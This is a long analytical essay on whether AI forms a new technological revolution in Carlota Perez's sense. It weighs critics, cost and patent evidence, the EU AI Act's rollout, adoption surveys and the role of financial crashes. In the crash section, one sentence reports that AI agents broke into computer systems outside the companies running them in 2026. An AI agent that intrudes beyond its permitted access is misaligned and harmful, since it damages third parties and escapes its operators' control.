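In *What Is AI's Place in History?*, Perez (2024) writes that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". She expects AI to transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. But in her theory only a cluster of technologies can drive a surge, and she puts AI in the cluster that mechanises mental work. AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful microprocessors. Computers and software were the first stage of this revolution, and the internet and the globalisation it allowed were the second.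 AI may become the third, along with robots and everyday devices connected to the internet.

Perez's main parallel is with plastics. In the 1930s, midway through the mass-production revolution, industry learned to make polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber, which soon entered almost every trade, from textiles to construction. They made many skills worthless and ruined several countries that had lived by exporting natural materials, yet they extended mass production rather than replacing it. Perez treats electricity similarly. It freed factories from drive belts and made trams and skyscrapers practical, but electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed cheap steel, so she counts electrical engineering as a branch of the steel revolution.

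The parallels show that a technology can change daily life enormously without restarting Perez's sequence. Her point about dependence on earlier technology is weaker, because she dates new revolutions from cars, which needed steel, and from microprocessors, which need electricity. If such dependence ruled out a new revolution, only the first would count.

Steel shows how a technology can move from one revolution to the next. In the 1860s, Bessemer steel improved the railways and engines of the second revolution. Later processes made steel cheap enough to become the key input of the third. Perez says the same of early computers, which existed for two decades before microprocessors put them at the centre of a revolution. She therefore thinks AI could blend into the computer revolution, as plastics blended into mass production, or could also prepare a sixth revolution in biotechnology, nanotechnology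 and new materials. In the second case, governments might have to complete the institutions of one revolution while the next was starting, as the United States did when mass production began there before the age of steel had matured in Europe.

Perez has kept to this classification despite AI's rapid progress since 2019. In October 2025 she told Lebdioui that AI was "the latest addition" to the information revolution, and The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025) reports the same view. She did not devise the classification to explain the recent boom, since she held it before ChatGPT existed. In a March 2019 post, which Stratechery reproduces, she compared the present to the 1930s and listed AI among the technologies that society had yet to shape.

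The length of the computer surge is a difficulty for Perez. Plastics arrived about 25 years after the Model T, whereas ChatGPT arrived 51 years after the microprocessor. Earlier revolutions started between 33 and 63 years apart, so a sixth could have begun at any time from 2004 and still fit the pattern. Perez accepts that this surge has been unusually long. She blames globalisation and financial speculation, which she thinks prolonged mass production and delayed the golden age of computing. If she had no such explanation, the computer revolution would count as a surge that ended without a golden age.

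### The case for a sixth surge

In *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?* (2024), published in the policy journal American Affairs, Yussef Robinson and Herman Mark Schwartz, a political economist at the University of Virginia, accept most of Perez's framework but think the fifth wave has run its course. They include in that wave the genetic engineering that began in the 1970s.

Much of Schwartz and Robinson's evidence concerns saturation. Smartphone sales peaked in 2018, and digital advertising has become a mature market. The cost per transistor fell steadily for decades but stopped falling after 2014. A new chip factory costs about $18 billion. Drug companies increased their research spending by about 250 per cent between 2000 and 2018 without winning approval for more new drugs. They also point out that Apple, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft announced $191 billion of share buybacks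 in a year instead of investing the money.

The buybacks have become weaker evidence since they wrote. By August 2025, The Irish Times reported, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were on course to spend about twice as much a year on data centres, so they had evidently found something to invest in. This spending is consistent both with Perez's view, if it is the computer revolution's next stage, and with her critics' view, if it is money leaving an exhausted revolution for a new one.

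The deeper disagreement is over whether the computer revolution has institutions that suit it. Perez thinks it still lacks them. Schwartz and Robinson think it got them in the 1980s and 1990s, when American courts and Congress strengthened patents and copyrights and let companies control their suppliers and franchisees closely without owning them. The Reagan administration also weakened protection for unions. A company such as Apple could then keep the designs, the brand and most of the profit while other firms employed most of the workers. In their view, these institutions suited the technology well, but they rewarded the owners of intellectual property and did little for wages.

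If Schwartz and Robinson are right, institutions can fit a technology without benefiting most people. Unlike mass producers, leading firms in the computer age could prosper without well-paid workers in their supply chains. Similar institutions might develop around AI fairly quickly, because powerful firms would want them. Perez would answer that such a system is politically unstable and has too few customers. Schwartz and Robinson also say that extreme inequality is neither economically robust nor politically sustainable, so they disagree with her more about what happened after 1980 than about what a government should want now.

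Some of Schwartz and Robinson's other objections to Perez are less convincing. They point out that American banks have earned lower returns on equity since the financial crisis than they did between 1984 and 2008, which is hard to reconcile with her view that finance takes profits away from production. But banks are only part of finance, and speculation can move to funds and markets outside them. Schwartz and Robinson also doubt that young people's taste for renting and for experiences signals a new way of life that could create demand, since many of them cannot afford houses and cars. That seems a fair warning against assuming that people choose what they consume freely.

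They expect the next wave to combine AI with cheap renewable electricity, new materials, gene editing and electric vehicles. AI helps design proteins and materials, and cheap electricity helps run AI. Perez would object that these technologies do not form a cluster. Her objection to counting green technologies as a revolution applies here too, since knowing how to train a language model does not help much with making solar panels or electric cars.

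Schwartz and Robinson present the new wave as one of three possible scenarios. In another, Perez is right and the fifth wave continues. In the third, owners and workers in threatened industries block the policies that a new wave needs, and a decade or more of weak growth and volatile inflation follows. Investors also have to judge whether a new wave has begun. *The AI Bubble Question*, by the technology research firm Creative Strategies, treats a sixth wave in its speculative early years as one of two scenarios.

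In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee divided history into a long era in which machines replaced muscle and a later one in which they replace brain power. Computers and AI both belong to the second era, so the question of whether AI is a new revolution does not arise. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), Perez objected that such a broad division hides the booms, crashes and reforms within each era. Her objection matters only if those episodes recur in an order regular enough to be useful, and the evidence for that is weak. Still, a division into two eras gives governments almost no guidance about timing.

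### Is there a new cheap input?

Perez's four conditions for a key input offer a more exact test. The input must have a low and falling price, seem inexhaustible in supply, be useful in almost every industry, and save capital and labour. For AI, the key input could be computing power or the output of AI models, such as text, program code and judgements about documents.

Computing power is useful everywhere, has cut costs for decades and is still getting cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, estimated in 2024 that the performance per dollar of AI chips was rising by about 30 per cent a year, enough to double it in a little over two and a half years. Schwartz and Robinson are right that transistors no longer get cheaper as they once did, but designers have partly made up for this by building chips for the calculations AI needs.

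The difficulty is the supply of electricity. A study of AI supercomputers by Pilz and colleagues found that the power needs of the leading machines had doubled every year since 2019, and that the largest needed about 300 megawatts in March 2025. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024 and would use more than twice as much electricity by 2030. That share is modest, but data centres cluster in a few places, and power stations and transmission lines take years to build. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner would reopen it, which suggests that the company did not see the supply as inexhaustible.

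Even if computing power passed the test completely, that would not show that AI is a new revolution. Perez already names microelectronics, and the cheap information it produces, as the key inputs of the surge that began in 1971, so a sixth revolution would need a different key input.

The output of AI models is the better candidate. Developers charge for it by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Stanford's AI Index for 2025 reported that the price of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell more than 280-fold, from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Epoch AI found in 2025 that prices for a given level of performance were falling between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though the fastest falls were recent and might not last. Oil and steel prices never fell nearly that fast.

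These figures exaggerate the fall in what users pay, because they hold quality fixed and users usually want the newest model. Newer models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a model uses 20 times as many tokens, the job costs twice as much. Firms care about the cost of finished work, including the time somebody spends checking it, and no comparable long-run data exist for that cost.

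A company can copy ordinary software, such as a spreadsheet program, almost without limit, but every answer from an AI model uses chips and electricity. The supply of AI output can therefore look inexhaustible only if better algorithms keep reducing the computation each answer needs, or if the number of chips and power stations grows fast enough.

AI output seems usable in almost every industry, since they all involve reading, writing and deciding. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users by August 2025. It is much less clear whether AI output cuts costs everywhere. According to the Irish Times, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that 95 per cent of the companies they surveyed were getting no return from their investments in generative AI. If AI were a key input in its early years, firms would have barely begun to reorganise and would have reported much the same, so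 the finding is weak evidence about the long run. It does mean that in 2025 AI output had not yet met the fourth condition.

On Perez's view, the input that AI makes cheaper is information, which computers have been making cheaper since the 1970s. An advocate of a sixth surge could answer that cheap information gave people more to read, whereas AI does some of the reading and decides what to do about it. If that makes judgement a separate input, it has become cheap for the first time. Whether judgement counts as a separate input depends on how much of their decision-making firms hand over to AI. Much of the argument that AI breaks with earlier automation also rests on this point about judgement.

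Perez's other requirement, a new infrastructure, counts against a sixth surge at present. She defines it as something that makes transport and communication faster, cheaper and more reliable, as canals, railways and the internet did. Data centres process information, but they reach their users through the existing internet. A looser definition that included any costly shared network, such as a larger electricity grid, would be easier for AI to meet but would exclude very little.

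### What patents show

In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generating a New Paradigm?*, Damioli, Van Roy and colleagues (2024) looked in patents for signs of a new paradigm in Dosi's sense, meaning a pattern for solving technical problems. They searched the titles and abstracts of patents worldwide for words connected with AI, grouped applications for the same invention in different countries into "families", and matched the applicants to a database of companies. This gave them 23,915 applicants and about 100,000 AI patent families from 2000 to 2016.

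Damioli and colleagues reasoned that a new paradigm spreads beyond the industries where it started and lets young firms overtake old ones. Within an established paradigm, large and experienced firms usually dominate. The data shifted toward the pattern they associate with a new paradigm.

| Measure | Early in the period | Late in the period |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI patents from the core computing, electronics and telecoms industries | about 50% (early 2000s) | about 35% (mid-2010s) |
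| Share from service industries outside that core | about 12% (early 2000s) | 36% (2016) |
| Share from the 50 most active applicants | about 50% (early 2000s) | under 30% (mid-2010s) |
| Share of active applicants filing their first AI patent | just over 55% (2006) | almost 70% (mid-2010s) |
| Average age of applicants at their first AI patent | 19 years (2006) | 12 years (2016) |

Some of this change comes from growth in the number of applicants, from 804 in 2000 to 5,531 in 2016. The top 50 were 6 per cent of applicants at the start and less than 1 per cent at the end, so their share of patents would probably have fallen even if the leading firms had kept their advantage. Comparing the applicants' AI patents with their other patents is more informative. In 2016, applicants founded since 2000 filed 55 per cent of the AI patents but only 25 per cent of the other patents.

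Damioli and colleagues also tested whether AI leads to other inventions, as a general-purpose technology should. Among 10,624 applicants that filed their first AI patent between 2003 and 2013, the average number of other patent families rose from 24.4 in the three years before to 43.6 in the three years after, an increase of about 79 per cent. Over similar periods, other patenting in the whole sample grew by about 6 per cent. But a firm may start patenting in AI because it is already expanding its research, and the study had no control group to separate this from an effect of AI. The tenth of applicants with the most earlier patents accounted for about four-fifths of the increase.

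Other studies favour continuity between AI and the computer revolution. Damioli and colleagues cite work by Igna and Venturini, which found that innovative European companies with earlier patents in computing and communications were more likely to patent in AI. They also cite research on patents and on factory management that treats AI as a further step in the computer revolution. These studies are compatible with their own results, since a new paradigm can grow out of an old one.

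A larger limitation is that the data stop in 2016, before large language models. Concentration was falling then, but it may since have risen among the most important models. By 2021 companies were building nearly all of the largest models, and training one now requires computing power that few can afford. OpenAI and Anthropic are young firms, as the theory of a new paradigm would predict, but they rely on much older firms for computers and money. The patent database also underrepresents American applicants. Above all, patents record inventions and cannot show whether an economy needs different institutions. The study supports a new paradigm in Dosi's sense during AI's early years but does not settle Perez's question about surges.

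In *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?* (2021), a conceptual paper, the innovation economists Simone Vannuccini and Ekaterina Prytkova take a third view. They doubt that AI is a general-purpose technology and describe it as a system technology. They draw on the historian Thomas Hughes's work on electricity networks, in which machines, companies and rules have to grow together and the slowest part holds up the rest. In AI the parts include data, algorithms and chips. If they are right, the history of electric utilities may be a better guide than the history of the electric motor, because governments regulated utilities as systems long before every factory had reorganised around electric power. A system technology can belong to an old revolution or a new one, so their classification does not settle AI's place in Perez's scheme.

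### What would decide the matter

Perez defines a paradigm partly by what the best firms treat as common sense, so the strongest evidence for a sixth surge would be a change in that common sense. She expects successful organisations in the present surge to be flexible networks that give their workers discretion. Schwartz and Robinson see a return to vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production. The electric-car makers Tesla and BYD have moved back into raw materials, and Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft are designing their own chips. But companies also integrate when they fear shortages, as many did after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. If vertical integration spread to ordinary firms and lasted once supplies were secure, it would be evidence against Perez's view that AI belongs to the present surge. A general move to companies in which a few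 people supervised AI systems that did most of the work would also be evidence against it.

The industries that AI is supposed to transform could provide a second kind of evidence. If biotechnology and materials companies began to share skills with AI companies and became some of their main customers, a new cluster would be forming. If AI mostly increased sales of chips, software and online services, it would look like the third stage that Perez describes. Researchers could measure this by extending the patent study beyond 2016 and counting how often AI patents share inventors or citations with patents in biology and chemistry.

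Prices will provide evidence sooner. A steady fall in the cost of finished work, including the cost of checking it, would support the view that AI is a new key input, especially if the fall continued while chips improved slowly. If electricity shortages kept that cost high, AI would not meet Perez's conditions for now, however capable it became.

Damioli and colleagues warn that a new paradigm is usually clear only in retrospect. Recognition may not take long, however, since Perez published her argument for a new "technological style" only twelve years after Intel introduced its microprocessor in 1971. If 2022 turns out to be the equivalent date for AI, a similar delay would make a well-founded judgement possible in about 2034. Governments that accept Perez's view would need to have rebuilt their institutions well before then.

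## How fast institutions are following AI so far

Perez estimates that public bodies trail firms by 20 to 30 years. A government in 2026 can use this estimate only if someone can say when the lag began and what would mark its end. Hindsight makes both dates easier to choose for earlier technologies, and trying different dates shows how much the length of the lag depends on them.

### How long earlier institutions took

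The table pairs each of Perez's five starting events with a law that responded, at least in part, to the new way of working. It also gives the count with either a different event or a different law.

| Starting event | Landmark law | Gap | One change | New gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill | 1833: British Factory Act | 62 years | Use the 1802 law on apprentices in mills | 31 years |
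| 1829: trial of the *Rocket* | 1844: British railway and company laws | 15 years | Use the 1855 law that limited shareholders' liability | 26 years |
| 1875: Carnegie's steel plant | 1890: first American antitrust law | 15 years | Use the 1914 law that created the Federal Trade Commission | 39 years |
| 1908: Ford's Model T | 1935: American labour and pension laws | 27 years | Start from Benz's motor car of 1886 | 49 years |
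| 1971: Intel's microprocessor | 2016: the EU's General Data Protection Regulation | 45 years | Use Sweden's data protection law of 1973 | 2 years |

The gaps average 33 years before the changes and 29 after them, both close to Perez's estimate. That agreement means little, because every gap changes by at least 11 years, and the microprocessor's falls from 45 years to 2. A government can't use the average to estimate the gap for one technology, because the individual gaps range from 2 to 62 years.

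The law is also less closely tied to the technology in some rows than in others. One of the 1844 laws let people form a company by registering it, but railway companies still needed their own Acts of Parliament to take land. Sweden's law dealt with records on large computers, which businesses had been buying for two decades, so counting from the microprocessor makes the Swedish parliament look quicker than it was.

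Still, the choices differ in a fairly consistent way. Governments act soonest against an obvious, specific harm, as the United States did over radio frequencies. They take longer to pass laws that cover the whole economy or provide enforcement staff. The 1802 law on apprentices had no paid inspectors, and mill owners mostly ignored it. Any comparison with AI therefore has to use the same kind of law on both sides, whether that is a first law or an enforced one.

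### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is the broadest law on AI that any large economy has passed. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour. It requires testing, record-keeping and human oversight for uses it classes as high-risk, such as ranking job applicants. It places separate duties on the developers of general-purpose models, the large models behind products like ChatGPT. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

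| Date | Step | Years since the ImageNet result (2012) | Years since ChatGPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission proposes the Act | 9 | −1 |
| August 2024 | Act enters into force | 12 | 2 |
| February 2025 | Bans on some uses apply | 13 | 3 |
| August 2025 | Duties of model developers apply | 13 | 3 |
| August 2026 | Commission can enforce those duties | 14 | 4 |
| December 2026 | Bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images apply | 14 | 4 |
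| December 2027 | High-risk duties apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 15 | 5 |
| August 2028 | High-risk duties apply to AI inside products such as medical devices | 16 | 6 |

Anyone who thinks, with Perez, that AI belongs to the computer revolution should add 41 years to the figures counted from 2012.

The Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, so the lag is negative if counted from ChatGPT. But the proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Parliament and the member states added those during the negotiations, where ChatGPT's success made them one of the main points of dispute. The nearest equivalent of the 1833 Factory Act, with its paid inspectors, is the AI Act's August 2026 stage. That gives a lag of 14 years counted from 2012 or four counted from 2022, both shorter than every gap in the historical table except Sweden's.

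No large country has yet rebuilt its labour law, pensions or schools around AI, and nothing matches the American laws of 1935. Perez's estimate could still be right if reforms on that scale took another decade, whichever starting date is used.

The European Commission can now evaluate developers' AI models, restrict access to the European market, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That is very few people to check the largest companies in the world, although the Factory Act started with only four inspectors for all the textile mills in Britain.

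The Commission's AI Office used its powers quickly. It sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, three weeks after the powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was pressing OpenAI and Anthropic to say how many safety incidents there had been that year and what the companies had changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners and researchers were urging it to move on to evaluations and fines. They also wanted the EU to be able to check developers' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

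Makrehchi suggests that existing governance is coping if audits and incident reports reliably reduce harm, and that a break with the past becomes more likely if harm grows faster than oversight. Four months of questions from a regulator are not enough to tell which is happening, but they do show that a regulator can start work within weeks once a law and staff are in place. Putting those in place took five years.

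### Why the high-risk rules slipped

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk AI have moved more slowly. They were due in August 2026 for uses such as hiring and in August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the first deadline by 16 months and the second by 12, and entered into force only six days before the first. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the official reasons were that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities meant to enforce the duties.

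In practice, the delay may extend past the official start dates. For high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, the Act applies only if their design later changes significantly. A private employer could therefore keep using a recruitment program released in early 2027 for years without the program having to meet the new requirements.

Yet the same amending law's bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images applied quickly, about four months after the law itself took effect. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on the day the bans applied, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta how they keep apps that make such images off their services.

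This record fits the gradualists best. The Act came without a financial crash or a discredited group of experts, and it extends existing product regulation to AI. It was held up because ordinary complements, such as standards and trained officials, were not ready. The record offers little support for the Kuhnian position, because the Act adds instruments to protect safety and rights, which were already European aims.

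### People use AI long before firms reorganise

By October 2025, less than three years after its release, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by OpenAI's count. Use at work has also spread quickly, but firms have been slower to make changes around it. The table compares four kinds of evidence. The figure for employees is from the polling company Gallup, as reported in 24 Chasa's *Парадоксът на 2026* (2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article. The figure for American firms is from a US Census Bureau series reproduced in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The rest come from *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which is based on 1,719 replies to a survey for the consultancy McKinsey. Agents here are AI systems that plan and carry out several steps of a job themselves, and large companies are those with revenue of at least $1 billion.

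| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| American employees who use AI at work | 21% (2023) | 52% (May 2026) |
| American firms that used AI in the past two weeks | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| Large companies using agents at scale | 27% (2025) | 40% (2026) |
| Smaller companies using agents at scale | about 22% (2025) | 22% (2026) |
| Companies reporting any gain in operating profit from AI | about 37% (2025) | 37% (2026) |
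| Companies reporting a large gain | about 6% (2025) | 6% (2026) |

The growth in individual use is the best evidence here that AI breaks with earlier technologies, since no earlier workplace tool reached so many employees so soon. But much of that use is light, which weakens the evidence. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries. More than two-thirds of them used AI regularly, but their use averaged only an hour and a half a week. *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* (MH&L News) reports that workers in small American businesses mostly use it to draft, summarise and brainstorm, and that only 6 per cent of users automate a whole procedure. Gradualists expect adoption to run ahead of reorganisation, so both the rapid spread and the light use are consistent with their view.

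### What the Census Bureau's survey can tell us

The survey of firms is harder to compare over time, because the Census Bureau has changed its question twice. Until November 2025 it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services", so a bakery whose owner wrote advertisements with ChatGPT could reasonably say no. The new wording covered "any of its business functions". A Federal Reserve (2026) note puts use at around 9 per cent of firms in the middle of 2025 on the old question, and the new one gave 17.3 per cent that November. Much of this apparent near-doubling in under five months came from the change in wording.

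The old series also misled people in the other direction. In November 2025, Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* used the series to argue that business adoption was flat and had fallen sharply at the largest firms. Willison (2026) calculates in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that, under the new wording, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30 per cent in February 2026 to 40.7 per cent in October.

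Willison attributes the second change to an executive order of September 2026 that told federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". The survey adopted the new name less than three weeks later. In the next results the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, although IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* says nobody has established why. The latest figure, 25.0 per cent at the start of November, is therefore not quite comparable with the ones in the table.

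Firm size explains part of the gap between surveys. The Census Bureau's headline figure gives a café with three staff the same weight as a bank. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18 per cent of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32 per cent of workers. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives and found that 69 per cent of firms used AI, probably because their question was looser and their mix of companies was different.

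If AI use kept growing as fast as it has since November 2025, half of American firms would be using AI by late 2029, seven years after ChatGPT's release. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until 1919, 37 years after Edison began selling electricity. But a firm counts as using AI if anyone there used it even once in two weeks, whereas a motor had to run machines all day.

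Firms also seem to have a rough idea of how much they will use AI. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study that compared firms' forecasts of their AI use with their actual use. In late 2025, just over 20 per cent expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21 per cent were by the following spring. In 2023, firms had expected faster growth than they achieved. A sudden break should lead firms to adopt AI sooner than they forecast, so these results modestly support the gradualists.

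### Few firms have changed much

Spending is far more concentrated than use. Inc. Russia reports data from Ramp, a payments company, on more than 85,000 American businesses in October 2026. About 57 per cent paid for AI, but the median firm spent $16.32 a month per employee. Among the 1 per cent that spent most, the median was about $10,200, over 600 times as much. Roughly 1 per cent of the firms supplied 80 per cent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earned from these businesses. Ramp's customers are not typical of American business, and free accounts don't appear in payments data.

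This concentration could be the start of a break, with a few firms reorganising completely before the rest have begun. But Perez also expects a small group of leading firms to work out the new methods with financial backing, so the concentration does not favour either view. It does count against the idea that AI's arrival in most firms has already changed how they work.

Profits and productivity have barely moved. Nine in ten of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues saw no effect from AI on employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. An October revision, summarised by 24 Chasa, covered almost 9,000 executives in seven countries and estimated that AI added about 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Both the gradualists and Perez expect a disappointing period before reorganisation, so these figures don't favour either account, though they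 do count against the view that widespread use is enough to bring large gains.

For followers of Kuhn, the employment figures matter more, because a labour ministry would need to see a visible failure before it doubted its aims, and AI has not caused one. Companies have even overestimated the job losses. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the share of companies expecting AI to shrink their workforce in 2025 was about twice the share that reported a reduction a year later. Officials can take that as a sign that their present approach still works for now, though 39 per cent of companies expect cuts in the coming year.

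### Code written and software released

Each stage of programming leaves a record, so programming shows why quick use of AI and slow reorganisation go together. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one in the same week a year earlier, so that the comparison group would contain fewer people already using AI.

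Demirer and colleagues found that developers who had adopted every generation of AI coding tools, up to agents that work unattended, saved 180 per cent more changes to their code. But they worked on only 50 per cent more projects and released 30 per cent more software. The number of new apps in four large marketplaces rose moderately, but people did not use new apps any more than before. The researchers cannot tell whether the extra apps were poor or whether users had not found them yet.

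They attribute the shrinking gains to the work people still do, such as reviewing code before anyone releases it. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if it cannot replace it at all. Demirer and colleagues estimate 0.25. If AI-assisted work and human work matter equally at a stage, that value gives

Y = ((A^(−3) + H^(−3)) / 2)^(−1/3)

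where Y is the stage's output, A is the AI-assisted work reaching it and H is the human work done there, all starting at 1. Suppose A rises 2.8-fold, as saved code changes did, and H stays the same. Output rises by 24 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise it by only 26 per cent. But if reviewers also became 25 per cent more productive, output would rise to 53 per cent above where it started. The equal weights are a simplification, and Demirer and colleagues link several stages in a chain, but the lesson for a firm is much the same. It gets most of the first gain soon after buying the tool, and more code does little for it until it changes the reviewing.

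Changing how work is reviewed takes longer than adopting AI tools, because an employee can start using a chatbot alone, but a new rule about who approves a release needs the agreement of managers, colleagues and sometimes customers. Among workers in small American businesses, 19 per cent said that staff had led the use of AI and 11 per cent said that their employer had. Tinkoff and colleagues found that the few companies reporting large gains redesign their procedures around AI instead of adding it to existing ones, though their gains may come from being better run.

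The estimate describes the tools of 2022 to 2026, and people who expect a break can fairly object that AI might also take over reviewing, in which case H would no longer limit output at that stage. Demirer and colleagues say future gains depend partly on how much review the code still needs. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which may be where much of the extra code goes. In the McKinsey survey, 32 per cent of companies had decided against buying some software because they could build it with AI.

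### Public agencies

Perez expects public bodies to be the slowest, but the evidence on them is thinner than the evidence on firms. Britain's National Audit Office surveyed 87 government bodies in autumn 2023 and found that 37 per cent had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes. The US Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 a year earlier. Agencies evidently do try new tools. But they are large organisations, and large companies adopt AI sooner than small ones, so a fair comparison would be with large companies rather than all firms.

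The evidence on reorganisation is weaker still. In the McKinsey survey, 17 per cent of respondents from the public and social sector said they had built software with AI instead of buying it, the lowest share of the 13 sectors. Only 71 people from the sector answered, and public purchasing rules may leave them less freedom to choose, so the result is at best slight support for Perez.

Regulation shows more clearly how governments add AI to existing institutions. EU member states had to name the authorities that enforce the AI Act by August 2025. More than a year after that deadline, Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) described Germany's arrangements as newly in place. The German government gave the main enforcement role to the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates telecommunications and energy, and left banks and insurers to their existing financial supervisor. Gradualists predict that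 existing agencies will take on new duties in this way, and the change resembles the small steps that Streeck and Thelen describe. Perez would call it the usual early response, in which governments fit a new technology into old structures.

Her claim that agencies copy the most successful firms is hard to test until those firms have settled on their methods. About 6 per cent of companies report large gains from AI, and they do not agree on how to organise the work, so a ministry that wanted to catch up in 2026 would not have known what to copy.

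## Whether institutions change only after a crash or a crisis

Slow reform in AI's early years would not surprise Perez or Hall. Perez expects governments to keep their institutions until a financial crash, and Hall expects them to do so until a policy fails in public and discredits the experts behind it. The second half of 2026 had a possible example of each. AI agents broke into computer systems outside the companies running them, and a few months later the shares of AI companies fell steeply.

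### How a crash moves power

In a passage from her 2002 book that Stratechery reproduces, Perez describes how the gap between companies' paper value and their real value widens during a boom. In her account, such growth cannot last. When prices collapse, a recession brings financiers "back to reality", and public anger makes it possible to rebuild institutions.

A crash shifts power by changing who depends on whom. While share prices rise, a company can pay its bills by selling new shares, so its managers worry more about investors than about customers. Opponents can accuse any politician who proposes new rules of ending the prosperity. After the crash, few people will buy new shares, and a company survives only if customers pay more than its products cost. Firms with working businesses buy the networks and factories of bankrupt rivals cheaply. Bankers who need a public rescue have little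 power to refuse its conditions.

The United States went through these steps in the 1930s. In 1933 a Senate inquiry led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora made leading bankers testify, and the public learned that J. P. Morgan and his partners had paid no federal income tax for two years. By mid-1934 Congress had passed the New Deal's main laws on banks and the stock market.

In the same passage, Perez says that many social innovations emerge gradually during installation, and that the urgency after a crash brings them together with new regulation. Before 1929, most American states already compensated injured workers, and a few had small old-age pension schemes. Her theory therefore allows plenty of minor reform during a boom, but predicts that governments will not combine the reforms into a national system until the boom has ended.

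### How often new technologies bring bubbles

The first step in Perez's sequence has some statistical support. In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles* (2018), Alina Sorescu, Sorin Sorescu and colleagues tested the share prices of companies behind 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. They found a bubble, defined as a rapid rise in price followed by a fall, in 73 per cent of cases. Alina Sorescu said in INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) that earlier research had mostly identified bubbles in hindsight, without a formal test.

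Bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, that the public knew more about when they went on sale, and that could make other products more valuable, as the smartphone did for apps. AI has all three features. Companies also sold more new shares in larger bubbles. Their shares still beat the market from the start of the bubble to its end, so investors as a group had not simply wasted their money. This agrees with Perez's view that speculation pays for useful things.

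The study gives less support to the rest of her sequence. Thirty-seven bubbles in 175 years is about one every five years, while Perez counts only four turning points in that time. Most of the bubbles must therefore have burst without a government rebuilding institutions afterward. The sample also includes only innovations that people later judged to be major, so it leaves out technologies that attracted money and came to nothing. The definition of a bubble requires a fall, so nobody can use it to classify a boom that is still going on.

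### Two crashes and no golden age

The computer revolution has had two large crashes. The Nasdaq index of mostly technology shares lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and the banking system nearly collapsed in 2008. Financial reform followed, as Perez would expect. Congress tightened company accounting rules in 2002, and in 2010 it increased bank supervision and created an agency to protect borrowers. But in her account, governments also had to steer investment and reverse the rise in inequality, and they mostly did neither.

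Perez's June 2022 blog post, *A long delayed golden age*, gave six reasons why the installation period had lasted so long. In *Articles and Blogs*, Perez says that three lie in the nature of the revolution and three in its context, and that the main ones are China and "decoupled global finance".

Both causes are plausible. When China joined the world economy, manufacturers gained access to hundreds of millions of low-paid workers and could keep making money from mass production for another generation. Shoppers in rich countries bought the cheap goods even when their wages hardly rose, which took some of the pressure off governments. Finance became decoupled in the sense that investors could profit from rising asset prices without paying for new production. After 2008, central banks pushed interest rates close to zero and bought bonds, so asset prices recovered long before wages did, and financiers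 did not stay weak for long.

Installation may also have lasted longer because computers, the internet and AI arrived decades apart. Each new technology gave investors another reason to speculate before institutions had adapted to the previous one.

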